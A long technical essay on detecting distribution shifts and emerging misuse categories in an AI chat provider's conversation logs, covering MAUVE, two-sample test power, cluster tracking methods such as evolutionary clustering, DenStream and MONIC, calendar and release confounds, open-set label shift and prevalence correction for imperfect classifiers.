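MAUVE produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of a p-value. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. They embed both samples, run k-means on them together, and count what share of each sample falls in each cluster. This gives two lists of shares, P and Q. They then form mixtures R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q and measure how poorly each mixture describes P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

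KL(P|R_λ) = Σ_j P(j) log[P(j)/R_λ(j)]

They do the same for Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points (exp(−c·KL(Q|R_λ)), exp(−c·KL(P|R_λ))) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The constant c only sets the scale, and they recommend setting it to 5. Identical lists of shares score 1, and lists with little overlap score close to 0.

MAUVE measures movement between clusters, so the score doesn't change if phishing replaces genuine business emails inside one cluster. The score also depends on the settings. Pillutla and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 and tried a different embedding model. They found that the scores could change, although the ranking of the texts hardly did. A single score therefore means little without a baseline computed the same way. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) adds that the method needs text embeddings to work well in practice.

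Seegmiller and Preum provide such a baseline for WildChat. They compared samples of 1,000 English prompts in 192 settings, separated by time, user group or region, and also compared random samples. They then fine-tuned three small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on prompts from one sample's source and tested them on prompts from the other source. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test source.

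| What separated the samples | Settings | Average MAUVE | How often the mismatched model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | not tested |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% |

A lower MAUVE score means more shift. By this measure, prompts from different regions had almost nothing in common. Prompts from different periods overlapped much more, though far less than random samples did, and the overlap shrank as the periods got further apart.

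The headline result, an average loss rate of 73%, measures how small models performed when fine-tuned on the wrong prompts. It doesn't measure how much the prompts changed, or directly show whether clusters appeared, grew or moved. The loss rate also doesn't follow MAUVE closely. Samples from different periods had a lower MAUVE than samples from different user groups, but the loss rate across periods was only half the rate across user groups. The models trained on older prompts won 37% of their comparisons and tied 16%, so the damage from time alone was modest.

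The regional result also needs some caution, because a few heavy users with one hobby could account for much of a region's sample. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for scripts about college sports. They suggest differences in culture and dialect as the explanation, and some regions were closer than others, with California and Tokyo scoring 0.54.

The sample has bigger gaps for studying misuse. It comes from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations and includes only the first prompt of each conversation, with duplicates removed. If hundreds of accounts had sent an identical prompt, which could be the clearest sign of a spam network, the sample would include that prompt only once.

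### How large a shift has to be

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of shift detectors on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers altered some images or removed images of one class, then checked how often each method detected the shift. The best method used a classifier already trained to label the images. It compared each of the classifier's outputs separately between the two samples, with a correction for running several tests, and detected 70% of shifts with 1,000 images and 79% with 10,000. With 1,000 images, the best version of MMD detected 61%, and a classifier trained to tell the samples apart detected 51%. The researchers didn't run MMD on larger samples because of the computation required.

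Small shifts were much harder to detect. When only 10% of the images were affected, the best method detected 54% of shifts with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Removing images of one class, the shift most like a change in a category's prevalence, went undetected 30% of the time even with 10,000 images.

A provider could copy the best-performing method by tracking the scores of its existing misuse classifiers. This takes little extra work, but a new kind of fraud may get the same scores as ordinary business emails. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reducing each record to a few numbers can hide a shift, though they consider this very unlikely unless somebody is trying to hide one. That assumption is reasonable for photographs but poor for fraud, because people committing fraud try to avoid detection.

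Misuse categories are usually far smaller than 10% of the log. If a category rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 1 before the rise and about 3 after. Even with no rise, about 8% of such samples would contain 3 or more. In samples of 100,000, the counts are about 100 and 300, and the difference is about ten times its standard error.

But the larger sample helps only if somebody counts that category separately. Suppose everything else in the log stays the same, and consider the best possible classifier for telling the months apart. When it meets a conversation in the category, it can guess the later month and be right three times out of four. For everything else, it can do hardly better than toss a coin. Its overall accuracy is 50.1%. The power of the test, by a formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab, is approximately

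Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)]

where ε is the accuracy above 50%, n is the number of held-out conversations, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% limit. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the power is about 16%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.5 million held-out conversations. Someone who already knew the category and simply counted it would need roughly 7,000 conversations from each month.

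Most of that gap comes from the guesses on unrelated conversations, which are effectively coin tosses. Accuracy gives every guess the same weight, so the random variation in these guesses obscures the few informative ones. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. In this example, a conversation in the category has odds of 3 to 1 of coming from the later month, while the others have odds of almost exactly 1 to 1 and so add very little noise. This should recover much of the lost power, provided the classifier has learned to recognise the category from a few hundred examples among hundreds of thousands of conversations.

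MAUVE would not detect this rise. Even if k-means gave the category its own cluster, the score would stay above 0.999, whereas two random samples from WildChat scored only 0.96 on average.

### Testing cluster by cluster

Testing smaller parts of the log helps because most of the noise comes from unrelated conversations. Suppose the fraud lies within a cluster of business emails that makes up 2% of conversations in May, and is 5% of that cluster, or 0.1% of all conversations. If it rises to 0.3% of all conversations in June and everything else is unchanged, it becomes 0.3/2.2, or about 14%, of the cluster. If the analyst takes equal numbers of conversations from the cluster in each month, the best possible classifier is right 54.3% of the time, and about 830 held-out conversations give 80% power. Getting that many, plus the same number for training, takes about 40,000 conversations a month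 from the whole log.

A simpler option is to test whether each cluster's share of the log has changed. The analyst should cluster both months together, as MAUVE does, without giving the algorithm the month labels. If k-means runs only on May's data, its centres fit May slightly better than June, and some clusters' shares may seem to change for that reason alone.

A single test of all the shares can also give small clusters more weight. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, as Gretton and colleagues note, divides each squared difference by the expected share. The fraud then adds 0.000004/0.001 = 0.004 and the recipes 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002, so the fraud counts twice as much as the recipes. With thousands of clusters, though, random variation in the others can still hide growth in one, and you can't tell from a single result which cluster grew.

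Testing each cluster separately creates the opposite problem. With 1,000 clusters and a 5% limit, about 50 will look significant even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues also used. It divides the limit by the number of tests, so here a cluster's p-value has to be below 0.00005. If the category has its own cluster, detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% with 80% power then takes about 22,000 conversations a month, only around three times as many as a single test would need. Less strict corrections exist, but many rely on assumptions about how the tests are related, and cluster shares are related because they must add up to 100%.

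All these calculations assume that conversations are independent. If one account wrote 200 of the 300 fraud conversations in June, the rise may be real, but it reflects one person's behaviour and is poor evidence of a trend. When shuffling the month labels, the analyst should keep each account's conversations from a month together. This usually gives larger, more accurate p-values.

Detectors that use clusters can still miss changes in rare categories. Prenkaj and Velardi (2023), in *Unsupervised Detection of Behavioural Drifts with Dynamic Clustering and Trajectory Analysis*, follow the centres of the densest clusters. This suits their aim of capturing overall trends in monitored behaviour, but it would miss small clusters in a log. Pohl (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *How Well do Clustering Similarities-Based Concept Drift Detectors Identify Drift*, tested two other detectors. One raises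 an alarm when the average distance from records to their cluster centres leaves its usual range. Because that average covers the whole sample, a change in a rare category has little effect on it. Both of the detectors Pohl tested worked on artificial data, but neither seemed suitable for real data.

### Weekends and tax deadlines

A test can also correctly detect a shift that nobody needs to investigate. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. April 2026 had 8 weekend days out of 30, and May had 10 out of 31. If every day had the same traffic and people's habits stayed the same, personal use would rise from 39.0% to 39.8% between the two months. With 100,000 conversations a month, that increase is almost four standard errors, so a two-sample test would flag it.

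Comparing weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends keeps the ordinary differences between them from looking like a shift in use. In a test that shuffles labels, the analyst can do the same by swapping Mondays only with other Mondays. The time of day can matter too, because recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. If an outage removes one evening from the log, the share of recipe requests falls and other categories seem to grow.

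Yearly events are harder to account for. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Tax fraud may well follow the same calendar. The natural comparison is with the previous April, but the product, the users and the pipeline may all have changed since then.

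Comparing a suspicious category with similar harmless ones can help explain a rise. If tax fraud and ordinary tax questions both rise eightfold before the filing deadline, the deadline is enough to explain the increase. If fraud rises twentyfold while ordinary questions rise eightfold, something else is probably contributing. The comparison can still miss a change, because honest users and fraudsters may respond to the deadline differently, and because someone has to recognise the fraud before it can be counted.

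### Finding the cause

Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, detected a shift whose cause they already knew. They monitored processor and memory use in the software behind an automated valet-parking service for small driverless vehicles. One detector looked for a change in the average, another for a change in the shape of the distribution, and a third for unusual combinations of measurements. About ten minutes after they installed a software update, all three detectors had flagged a change.

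The detectors can signal a change but can't identify its cause. The researchers could connect the alarm to the update only because they had installed it themselves. A sudden rise in parking requests might have set off the same detectors. The study also covers only one such event, and some readings were already close to the alarm limit. For example, the detector for the shape of the distribution stood at 0.1475 before the update, just under its limit of 0.15.

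They also chose settings to avoid false alarms. All three detectors had to agree, and two of them required at least 40% of the measured features to change. This is sensible when an alarm leads to retraining a model, but a provider that used the same rule on its logs would miss almost all rare misuse. For one detector, they set a minimum size of difference instead of a p-value, which is worth copying because even trivial differences become statistically significant in very large samples.

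A provider can test whether a product release caused a shift by giving the new version to a random half of its accounts and leaving the rest on the old one. Both halves cover the same dates and news events and, on average, the same kinds of users. The table gives hypothetical prevalences of a fraud category.

| Accounts | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Old version in both months | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| New version from 1 July | 0.10% | 0.30% |

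The product stayed the same for the first group, so its 0.05-point rise comes from changes in who used it and what they did. The 0.15-point difference between the groups in July is the effect of the release. If the provider had released the new version to everyone, it would have seen a 0.20-point rise and might have attributed all of it to the release.

Even a clean experiment does not settle whether the release enabled more fraud or only made fraud easier to recognise in the log. The provider can check this by running the same conversations through both pipelines. The 0.05 points could also come from new users or from new habits among existing ones, and the provider needs account histories to tell which.

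Random assignment works less well against people who are trying to get around it. Suppose a fraud ring runs 200 sessions a month, spread evenly across 40 accounts, and 20 of the accounts get a new version that can read uploaded files. If the ring finds this useful, it may move all its work to those 20 accounts. Fraud then rises by 100 sessions in the group with the new version and falls by 100 in the other group. The release seems to have caused a lot of fraud, although the total hasn't changed. The provider should also check the total, and put accounts in the same group if it knows they are linked.

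Staged releases often start small, which helps catch crashes but makes rare misuse hard to measure. If the first 1% of accounts produce 2,000 sessions, a provider would expect 3 fraud sessions at a prevalence of 0.15% and 6 at 0.30%. Even if the prevalence were 0.15%, the provider would see six or more by chance about 8% of the time.

Many staged releases aren't random. A company may begin with one country, paying customers, or volunteers. The regional differences in WildChat suggest that comparing users in the first country with everyone else could be misleading. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with its chat products has a similar limitation, even among sessions that used the same model. People chose which product to use, and those who chose Claude Code may delegate more in any product.

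If the provider can't release a new version to users at random, it can follow one version over time, keeping that version, the logging and the pipeline fixed. Product changes then can't explain a shift, so it must come from calendar effects, a change in who the users are, or a change in what they do. The main risk is that the people who stay on an old version become less typical as others leave. Fraudsters, for example, may switch early if the new version suits them better, or late if it has stronger safeguards.

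### Two causes on one day

Suppose a provider adds file uploads and replaces its summariser on 1 July, and a fraud cluster then grows from 0.10% to 0.30% of sessions. If the cluster contains only fraud, its share of sessions is the prevalence of fraud multiplied by the proportion of fraud sessions that the pipeline puts in the cluster. A share of 0.30% could mean that 0.60% of sessions are fraud and the pipeline captures half of them, or that 0.30% are fraud and it captures them all. With more data, the provider could estimate the cluster's share more precisely, but it still couldn't determine the prevalence or the proportion captured.

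Reading the conversations can rule out some explanations, but not all of them. If most of the new sessions contain uploaded files, the upload feature is an obvious possible cause. But the same people might have pasted the text of those files into the chat in June, and the old summariser might have described those sessions as ordinary business correspondence. To choose between these explanations, the analyst has to assume something about how fraud appeared in the log in June, and the new summariser may have changed how it appears.

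Unless we know some limit on how a new version can change the records, the version alone can explain any change in the log, even if the same people kept using the product in the same way. That limit has to come from outside the log, either from an experiment or from knowing what the engineers changed.

A provider can avoid much of this by scheduling changes separately. If the new summariser starts a week after file uploads, the provider can compare the same weekdays before and after each change. If two product features have to launch together, the provider can randomise them independently, so that a quarter of accounts get both, a quarter get neither, and the rest get only one. This makes each group smaller, so rare categories take longer to measure.

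## Matching clusters over time and deciding what is new

After ruling out its own software as the cause of a change, a provider still has to work out which of July's clusters are new. K-means numbers clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 7 may contain requests for recipes in June and requests for fake invoices in July. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) clustered four collections of research abstracts separately and warns against comparing topic numbers or labels across collections.

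There are four main ways to connect the months:

- Cluster each month from scratch and match the results afterwards.
- Cluster July with a penalty for departing from June's clusters.
- Keep one set of clusters and update it with every record that arrives.
- Sort records into a fixed taxonomy and cluster only the ones that fit nowhere.

Clustering from scratch gives a new activity the best chance of getting its own cluster. But cluster borders move from run to run even when usage stays the same, so many apparently new clusters will be noise. The other three methods produce steadier charts, but for the same reason each can hide a small new kind of misuse inside an existing cluster.

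### A penalty for change

Chakrabarti, Kumar and Tomkins (2006), in *Evolutionary clustering*, start from two aims that can conflict. The clusters should fit the current data, and they shouldn't shift dramatically from one period to the next. Chi, Song and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Spectral Clustering by Incorporating Temporal Smoothness*, write the quantity to minimise as

Cost = α · CS + β · CT, with β = 1 − α

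CS, the snapshot cost, measures how badly the clusters fit this month's data. For k-means, it is the usual sum of squared distances. CT, the temporal cost, measures how much the clusters differ from last month's. In the k-means version by Chakrabarti and colleagues, the algorithm pairs each new centre with the nearest old one and adds up the distances. The analyst chooses α, and a smaller α makes the clusters change less from month to month.

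The penalty is good at breaking ties. In the earlier example with records at 0, 1, 10 and 11 and k = 3, k-means could stop at either of two equally good solutions. If last month's centres were at 0, 1 and 10.5, one solution has a temporal cost of 0 and the other 1.5, so the algorithm will always choose the one with a cost of 0.

It also makes new groups harder to separate. Suppose the 20 phishing requests in the cluster with 380 business emails are new this month, and the two groups' averages are 0.6 apart. Giving the phishing its own centre lowers the snapshot cost by about 6.8. But that centre is 0.6 from the nearest centre from last month, whereas keeping the groups together moves the shared centre by only 0.03, so splitting raises the temporal cost by 0.57. With α = 0.05, the split lowers the weighted total by 0.05 × 6.8 = 0.34 and raises it by 0.95 × 0.57 = 0.54, so the phishing stays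 in the business cluster.

In this setting, a new group of m records at distance d from an old centre gets its own centre only if

m > β/(αd)

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.6, that means a new group must have at least 32 sessions. Waiting doesn't help a smaller group, because next month's penalty starts from the shared centre and is slightly larger. The snapshot cost grows with the number of records but the temporal cost doesn't, so a larger log needs a larger β/α to keep the clusters equally steady, which raises the minimum size of a new group.

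Chi and colleagues object to pairing cluster centres because a tiny movement can change which centres pair up, and because the method penalises movement even when the groups stay the same, as when a fleet of vehicles drives together. One of their alternatives applies this month's grouping to last month's data and measures how well it fits.

This requires the same members in both months, so it could work for accounts but not for sessions. Suppose 20 accounts switch from business email to phishing in July. Separating them improves the fit in July but hardly at all in June. With α = 0.5, that split counts for about half as much as an equally sharp distinction that existed in both months. The clustering could easily use the centre to separate sweet recipes from savoury ones instead, because that difference is old.

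### Updating clusters record by record

*DenDrift* (Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho, 2021) describes DenStream, an algorithm that groups records as they arrive instead of reclustering the whole log. It keeps many small groups, called micro-clusters, and tries to add each new record to the nearest one. If that would make the micro-cluster's radius too large, the record starts a new micro-cluster. Each micro-cluster has a weight that grows as records arrive and fades when they stop. When the analyst asks for clusters, the algorithm joins heavy micro-clusters that lie close together and leaves out the light ones as outliers.

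A provider could use this to notice a scam within days instead of waiting for the end of the month. It would also suit a provider that has to delete conversations quickly, because the algorithm needs only summaries of the micro-clusters.

However, because old records fade, misuse must recur at a minimum rate to form a cluster. In DenStream, a record's weight halves every 1/λ steps. Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho used λ = 0.1 and a minimum weight of 9 on real data. If a step is one day, a scam with one session a day reaches a weight of about 15, enough to form a cluster. A scam with one session every other day never reaches 8, so it remains an outlier even if it runs for years.

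DenDrift adds a drift detector, which resets the clusters when many members change and don't change back. Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho tested it on 92 days of logs from the security company F-Secure. The logs recorded which programs ran on about 2,000 computers. On day 43, it detected that more than 100 computers had changed, and the researchers traced this to a pilot test that had begun a few days earlier. Resetting the clusters improved accuracy by about 10%, but this is weak evidence because the logs had no true labels, and the researchers derived substitute labels from the same compressed data they clustered.

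In one version of the data, more than 150 computers changed suddenly but temporarily on day 72. DenDrift classed this as an outlier and didn't reset. That's sensible for keeping a model up to date, but someone looking for misuse would want to know why so many computers briefly changed together. Process mining techniques also typically filter out momentary changes, and work on drift usually covers only permanent ones, according to Sato and colleagues. A three-day fraud campaign is a momentary change, so a provider that uses these methods should send some of the discarded outliers to reviewers.

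### Matching by shared members

In *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions* (2013), Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues look back on MONIC, a method they published in 2006 for matching separate clusterings. MONIC treats a cluster as the set of its members and measures what share of an old cluster's members ended up in each new one, counting only members that exist at both times. For example, suppose 100 accounts form a cluster in June, 40 of them are still active in July, and 30 of those 40 are together in one July cluster. The overlap is 30/40, or 75%.

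The analyst needs a high threshold for calling a cluster the same as an earlier one and a lower threshold for calling it a fragment of one. *Monitor Changes in Cluster Solutions of Dynamic Datasets* (Atif, 2021), a software package that implements MONIC, sets these to 0.7 and 0.3 by default.

| Event | What happens to the members | What to check in a chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Most of an old cluster's members are in one new cluster | Whether a small new group has joined them |
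| Split | An old cluster's members are spread over several new clusters | Whether the analyst raised k |
| Merger | Most members of several old clusters are in one new cluster | Whether summaries have become less detailed |
| Disappearance | An old cluster has no match among the new ones | Whether the log stopped recording something |
| Birth | A new cluster has no match among the old ones | Whether the borders moved, or the activity existed in an earlier month |

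MONIC also tracks changes in the size, compactness and position of clusters that survive, so it would detect a misuse category that doubles in size without changing its membership much.

The test closest to misuse detection comes from network security. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues, 2024) adapted MONIC to traffic arriving at a block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic comes from scanners and infected computers. Over 20 days, the researchers grouped about 8,000 active senders a day into 50 to 70 clusters and matched 60% to 70% of the clusters to known activity. That left 10 to 20 new clusters a day, few enough for an analyst to read.

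The researchers already knew about 13 kinds of coordinated senders, such as publicly declared scanners. About 85% of the clusters of these senders survived from one day to the next, compared with 72% of the others. This is good evidence that the method can follow stable groups. The researchers examined only some of the new clusters by hand, so it's less clear how many were really new.

Huang and colleagues call a cluster a novelty only if it matches nothing from any earlier day, so activity that returns after a gap is not counted as new. *TextLuas* (2015), a tool for tracking clusters of documents, similarly lets a cluster go unobserved for several periods before treating it as dead. In monthly data, tax phishing could be absent from May to March, so a provider would have to wait at least 12 months before treating its cluster as dead.

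Chat accounts would be harder to follow than network senders. Suppose a provider bans 80 of the 100 accounts in a fraud cluster, and their owners register new ones. Only 20% of the old members remain, and Huang and colleagues' rules class a cluster as inactive when fewer than 30% of its members remain. The provider's chart would show the fraud ending in the month of the bans, although the same people were continuing it from new accounts.

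### How the threshold decides what is new

The same account can appear in both June and July, but a session happens only once, so session clusters from the two months have no members in common. One substitute for shared members is to run July's records through June's model and see which June cluster each record would have joined.

Suppose a July cluster has 200 records. June's model assigns 90 of them to cluster A and 60 to cluster B, and leaves 50 unassigned because they are too far from every June centre. The best overlap is 90/200, or 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the July cluster matches no June cluster and goes to a reviewer as a possible new category. With a threshold of 40%, it counts as a continuation of A, and probably nobody reads it.

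If the 200 records are a random sample of a larger group, the 45% has a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%. Another sample from that group could therefore give the opposite result under either threshold.

The result also depends on June's model being able to leave records unassigned, which plain k-means never does. If half of the 50 unassigned records went to A, the overlap would be 115/200, or 57.5%, and the cluster would pass even the higher threshold. The provider therefore needs to set a maximum distance from a centre, beyond which a record stays unassigned.

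The 45% is the share of the new cluster that comes from A. MONIC's overlap instead measures the share of A that went to the new cluster. If June's model assigns only 100 of July's records to A, the 90 shared records make up 90% of them. MONIC's rules would then normally count A as having survived, although more than half of the new cluster came from elsewhere. If the model assigns 2,000 records to A, the 90 are just 4.5% of them, and the new cluster is at most a small offshoot of A. Huang and colleagues added the first measure to MONIC's rules, and both are worth calculating.

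Even a high overlap doesn't rule out new misuse. If 940 of the 1,000 records in a July cluster come from A, the cluster matches A, but the other 60 could be a new fraud. Reviewers should look at unassigned records in surviving clusters too. In the example with 200 records, I would have them read the 50 unassigned ones first, whichever threshold applies.

The provider can see how many false alarms a threshold causes by splitting one month's records at random into two halves, clustering each half and matching the results. Both halves contain the same activities, so nearly every unmatched cluster is a false alarm. If a threshold of 50% leaves 150 clusters unmatched and 40% leaves 60, the provider can weigh reading 90 more clusters against the risk that the lower threshold misses a new activity.

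### Matching by position

Civitarese and Bettini (2026), in *X-BCD*, also had to match clusters whose members don't recur. They used sensors in the homes of 17 people with mild cognitive impairment to follow routines such as sleep and cooking. Each record was a day, and a cluster was a group of similar days. To compare two clusters, they calculated

S = 0.7 · exp(−d²/2σ²) + 0.3 · V

Here d is the distance between the two centres, and σ is the clusters' typical spread along one feature. V is 1 if their variances agree on every feature, and falls towards 0 as the variances diverge. Civitarese and Bettini link an old cluster to a new one if S is at least 0.5, then count the links. A new cluster with no links is novel, and an old cluster with no links has disappeared. An old cluster with several links has split, and a new cluster with several links is a merger of old ones. If two clusters link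 only to each other, the routine has continued, and a separate score shows how much it drifted.

They had no record of when the patients' routines changed, so they couldn't measure accuracy. They chose 0.5 because small changes to it made little difference to the results.

A provider couldn't simply copy that threshold for text embeddings. If each embedding has p numbers, the centres of two samples of m records from unchanged activity will be about σ√(2p/m) apart. With Clio's 768 numbers and 200 records, that is about 2.8σ, and S is roughly 0.3. The rule would report that one cluster had disappeared and another had appeared, even though nothing had changed. Each cluster would need more than 600 records to be matched reliably, and a new kind of misuse rarely has that many. Matching centres may still work with fewer dimensions or a different threshold, but the provider should first test it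 on two halves of one month's records.

### Ninety days of customer support

Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations*, maintained one set of clusters over time for a cloud provider's support chats. They began with 90,048 sessions from April to September 2024. A language model extracted about 148,200 separate concerns, such as a crashed server or a late refund, and sorted them into seven service groups. Clustering within the groups produced 614 clusters.

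For the next 90 days, they added 400 to 500 new chats a day without reclustering. The system found the five closest clusters for each new concern, and a language model picked one of them or none. Unmatched concerns went into a pool until at least ten similar ones could form a cluster. If a cluster became unusually spread out and quality in its service group was poor, the language model split it. It also decided whether to merge clusters with very similar centres and whether to archive small clusters that had received no new concerns for 30 days.

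The system made 61 splits, archived 12 clusters and merged 31 of 43 candidate pairs. (Other passages in the paper give 46 splits and 34 mergers.) The main measure of quality was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when records are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The score averaged 0.72 at the start, and it and a second measure stayed within about 20% of their starting values. In one service group on day 30, the score was 0.72 when the language model chose the cluster and 0.53 when the choice was based on similarity alone.

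These results suggest that a provider can keep clusters tidy for three months without reclustering from scratch. They are much weaker evidence about discovery, because a tidy cluster can still contain the wrong conversations. Pattnayak and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on internal measures like this one.

Two of their rules would also need changing for misuse. If a fraud makes up 0.1% of 450 chats a day, collecting ten examples takes about 22 days. Merging similar clusters is also riskier. In their example, the system sensibly merged "refund not received" with "delayed refund processing", which are the same complaint. Honest and fraudulent refund requests might be just as similar, but an investigator needs to see them separately. A provider that merges clusters should at least keep the old assignments so that it can undo a bad merge.

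No one appears to have published a test of any of these methods on misuse clusters in chat logs. Huang and colleagues studied misuse but not in conversations, and Pattnayak and colleagues did not look for misuse in the conversations they studied.

A provider could run its own test with a fraud it knows about. It would remove the fraud's sessions from the June and July logs, build June's clusters, and then put 5, 20 or 100 of the sessions back into July. The smallest number that produces a candidate for review shows how sensitive the method is. The test will probably overstate that sensitivity, since engineers may have tuned the pipeline on the same fraud.

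### What a taxonomy leaves over

A fixed taxonomy needs no matching over time because its categories keep their definitions. The provider clusters only the records that fit no category, and a rise in their share from, say, 3% to 5% is already a hint of something new. When reviewers confirm a new category, they add it to the taxonomy and also apply its definition to earlier months if those records still exist. Otherwise, the category's time series will start with a jump from zero in the month it was defined.

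Misuse that a classifier assigns to an existing category is never among the records left over for clustering. Clustering a sample from each category as well would help, but it would require more reviewing.

The leftovers can also be very large. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, sorted prompts into 20 clusters that covered only 47.6% of the prompts, and the smallest cluster had 534. Those clusters are adequate for describing the main topics, but a new kind of misuse with 50 prompts would probably be among the prompts they left out. Leftovers are usually more varied too. In the customer-support study, the "Others" group had about 96 concerns per cluster, compared with 278 for storage, so reviewers would have to read nearly three times as many cluster descriptions to cover the same number of concerns.

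Some new clusters come from software rather than from people changing what they do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined a larger version of WildChat and found a surge of near-identical conversations after September 2024. It counts a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations in the dataset share its first 500 characters. Templated conversations make up 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common templates account for over 15%. The study therefore bases its main WildChat results on earlier data.

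Clustering that log month by month would probably show several large new clusters in late 2024, even if a handful of automated programs caused them. When looking for misuse, the provider should label templated clusters instead of deleting them, because a spam network can produce the same pattern.

### The share of a category nobody has labelled

A cluster's size is a poor estimate of how common a new activity is. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, work out when the data can reveal the true share. They assume label shift, in which only the shares of the known categories change, and allow one new category to appear:

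p_t(x) = Σ_j p_t(j) p_s(x|j) + p_t(new) p_t(x|new)

The earlier month, s, has labels, but the later month, t, doesn't. The sum runs over the known categories j. The analyst knows what records in each of those categories look like, but must estimate all the shares without knowing what the new category looks like.

Garg and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless some kinds of record never come from the new category and those records are enough to work out the mix of known categories. They also prove that meeting this condition is not sufficient. One sufficient condition is that every known category has some records that no other category produces, including the new one. Another is that the new category shares no records with the known ones, and the known ones differ enough for the analyst to work out their mix.

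Suppose there are two known categories, recipes and business emails. In June, half of the recipe sessions mention an oven temperature, a fifth of the business emails mention a meeting agenda, and no other sessions mention either. In July, 15% of sessions mention an oven temperature, so recipes make up 30%. Another 13% mention an agenda, so business emails make up 65%. The remaining 5% must be something new.

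Suppose the new category is a fraud that imitates business email so well that a fifth of its sessions also mention an agenda. Agendas then appear in 14% of sessions, the estimate for business email rises to 70%, and the new category seems not to exist. Nobody can check for this in advance, because it depends on what an undiscovered category looks like.

A logging change causes the opposite error by breaking the assumption that p_s(x|j) = p_t(x|j). Suppose July has 30% recipes, 70% business emails and no fraud, but the log now cuts off long messages and loses a tenth of the mentions of oven temperatures and agendas. Oven temperatures appear in 13.5% of sessions and agendas in 12.6%. The estimated shares are then 27% recipes and 63% business emails, which leaves 10% for a new category that doesn't exist. For a real new category with a share of 0.1%, losing one mention in a thousand would roughly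 double the estimate. If the provider still has June's labelled sessions, it can cut them off in the same way and recalculate how often the mentions appear in each category.

When there are many known categories, estimating each share separately lets the errors add up. Garg and colleagues found that this grossly underestimates the new category's share. Their method, PULSE, first estimates the mix of known categories and reweights the old data to match it. It then estimates the new category's share in a single step. On seven datasets, including newsgroup posts and medical images, PULSE improved classification accuracy by 10% to 25% over more general methods. However, it treats everything new as one category, so it would group together two scams that began in the same month.

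### Keeping the activity apart from the verdict

A rule change, like the earlier ban on imitating candidates, can also make a misuse category appear suddenly. Suppose the ban starts on 1 June, and users ask for messages in a candidate's voice in 400 sessions in May and 420 in June.

| Count | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that imitate a candidate | 400 | 420 |
| Misuse under the rules in force at the time | 0 | 420 |
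| Misuse under June's rules | 400 | 420 |

A provider that stores only the verdicts sees only the middle row, which looks like a sudden outbreak. It's better to store what each session did in one field and keep a separate, dated list of which activities break the rules. A policy revision then changes the list but not the activity counts, and the provider can recalculate any month under any version of the rules.

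This works only if the activity categories are specific enough. If the new rule exempts parody and the provider never recorded which sessions were parodies, somebody has to reread the sessions, which is impossible once the provider has deleted them. The descriptions also need to be neutral. "Writes messages in a candidate's voice" will still be accurate after the next rule change, but "election deception" may not be. Clio's naming prompts slightly favour descriptions of harm, so a provider that wants neutral activity names would have to change the prompts.

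Whether a session is misuse sometimes depends on facts that aren't part of the activity. For example, scanning a company's network for weaknesses is ordinary security work if the owner has given permission, and an attack otherwise. Both belong in the same activity cluster, so the misuse verdict has to apply to the individual session or account.

Users also respond to new rules. If the count of candidate imitations falls from 420 to 150 in July, some people have probably stopped, while others may have started asking for "a speech in a folksy style" without naming anyone.

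## Estimating whether a misuse category has grown

Once reviewers have defined a category from a cluster, a provider can use a classifier, usually a language model, to check every session against the definition. The classifier will miss some cases and flag some innocent sessions. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other sessions it flags.

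Suppose 633 of 100,000 sessions are fraud, s is 80% and f is 1%. The classifier flags 506 of the fraud sessions and 994 of the others, which together make up 1.5% of the log. It classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but two thirds of the sessions it flags aren't fraud. Real classifiers can do worse. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human reviewer confirmed only 16% of one detector's flags.

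### Correcting the count

If π is the true share of fraud, the share that the classifier flags is

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (0.015 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.63%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

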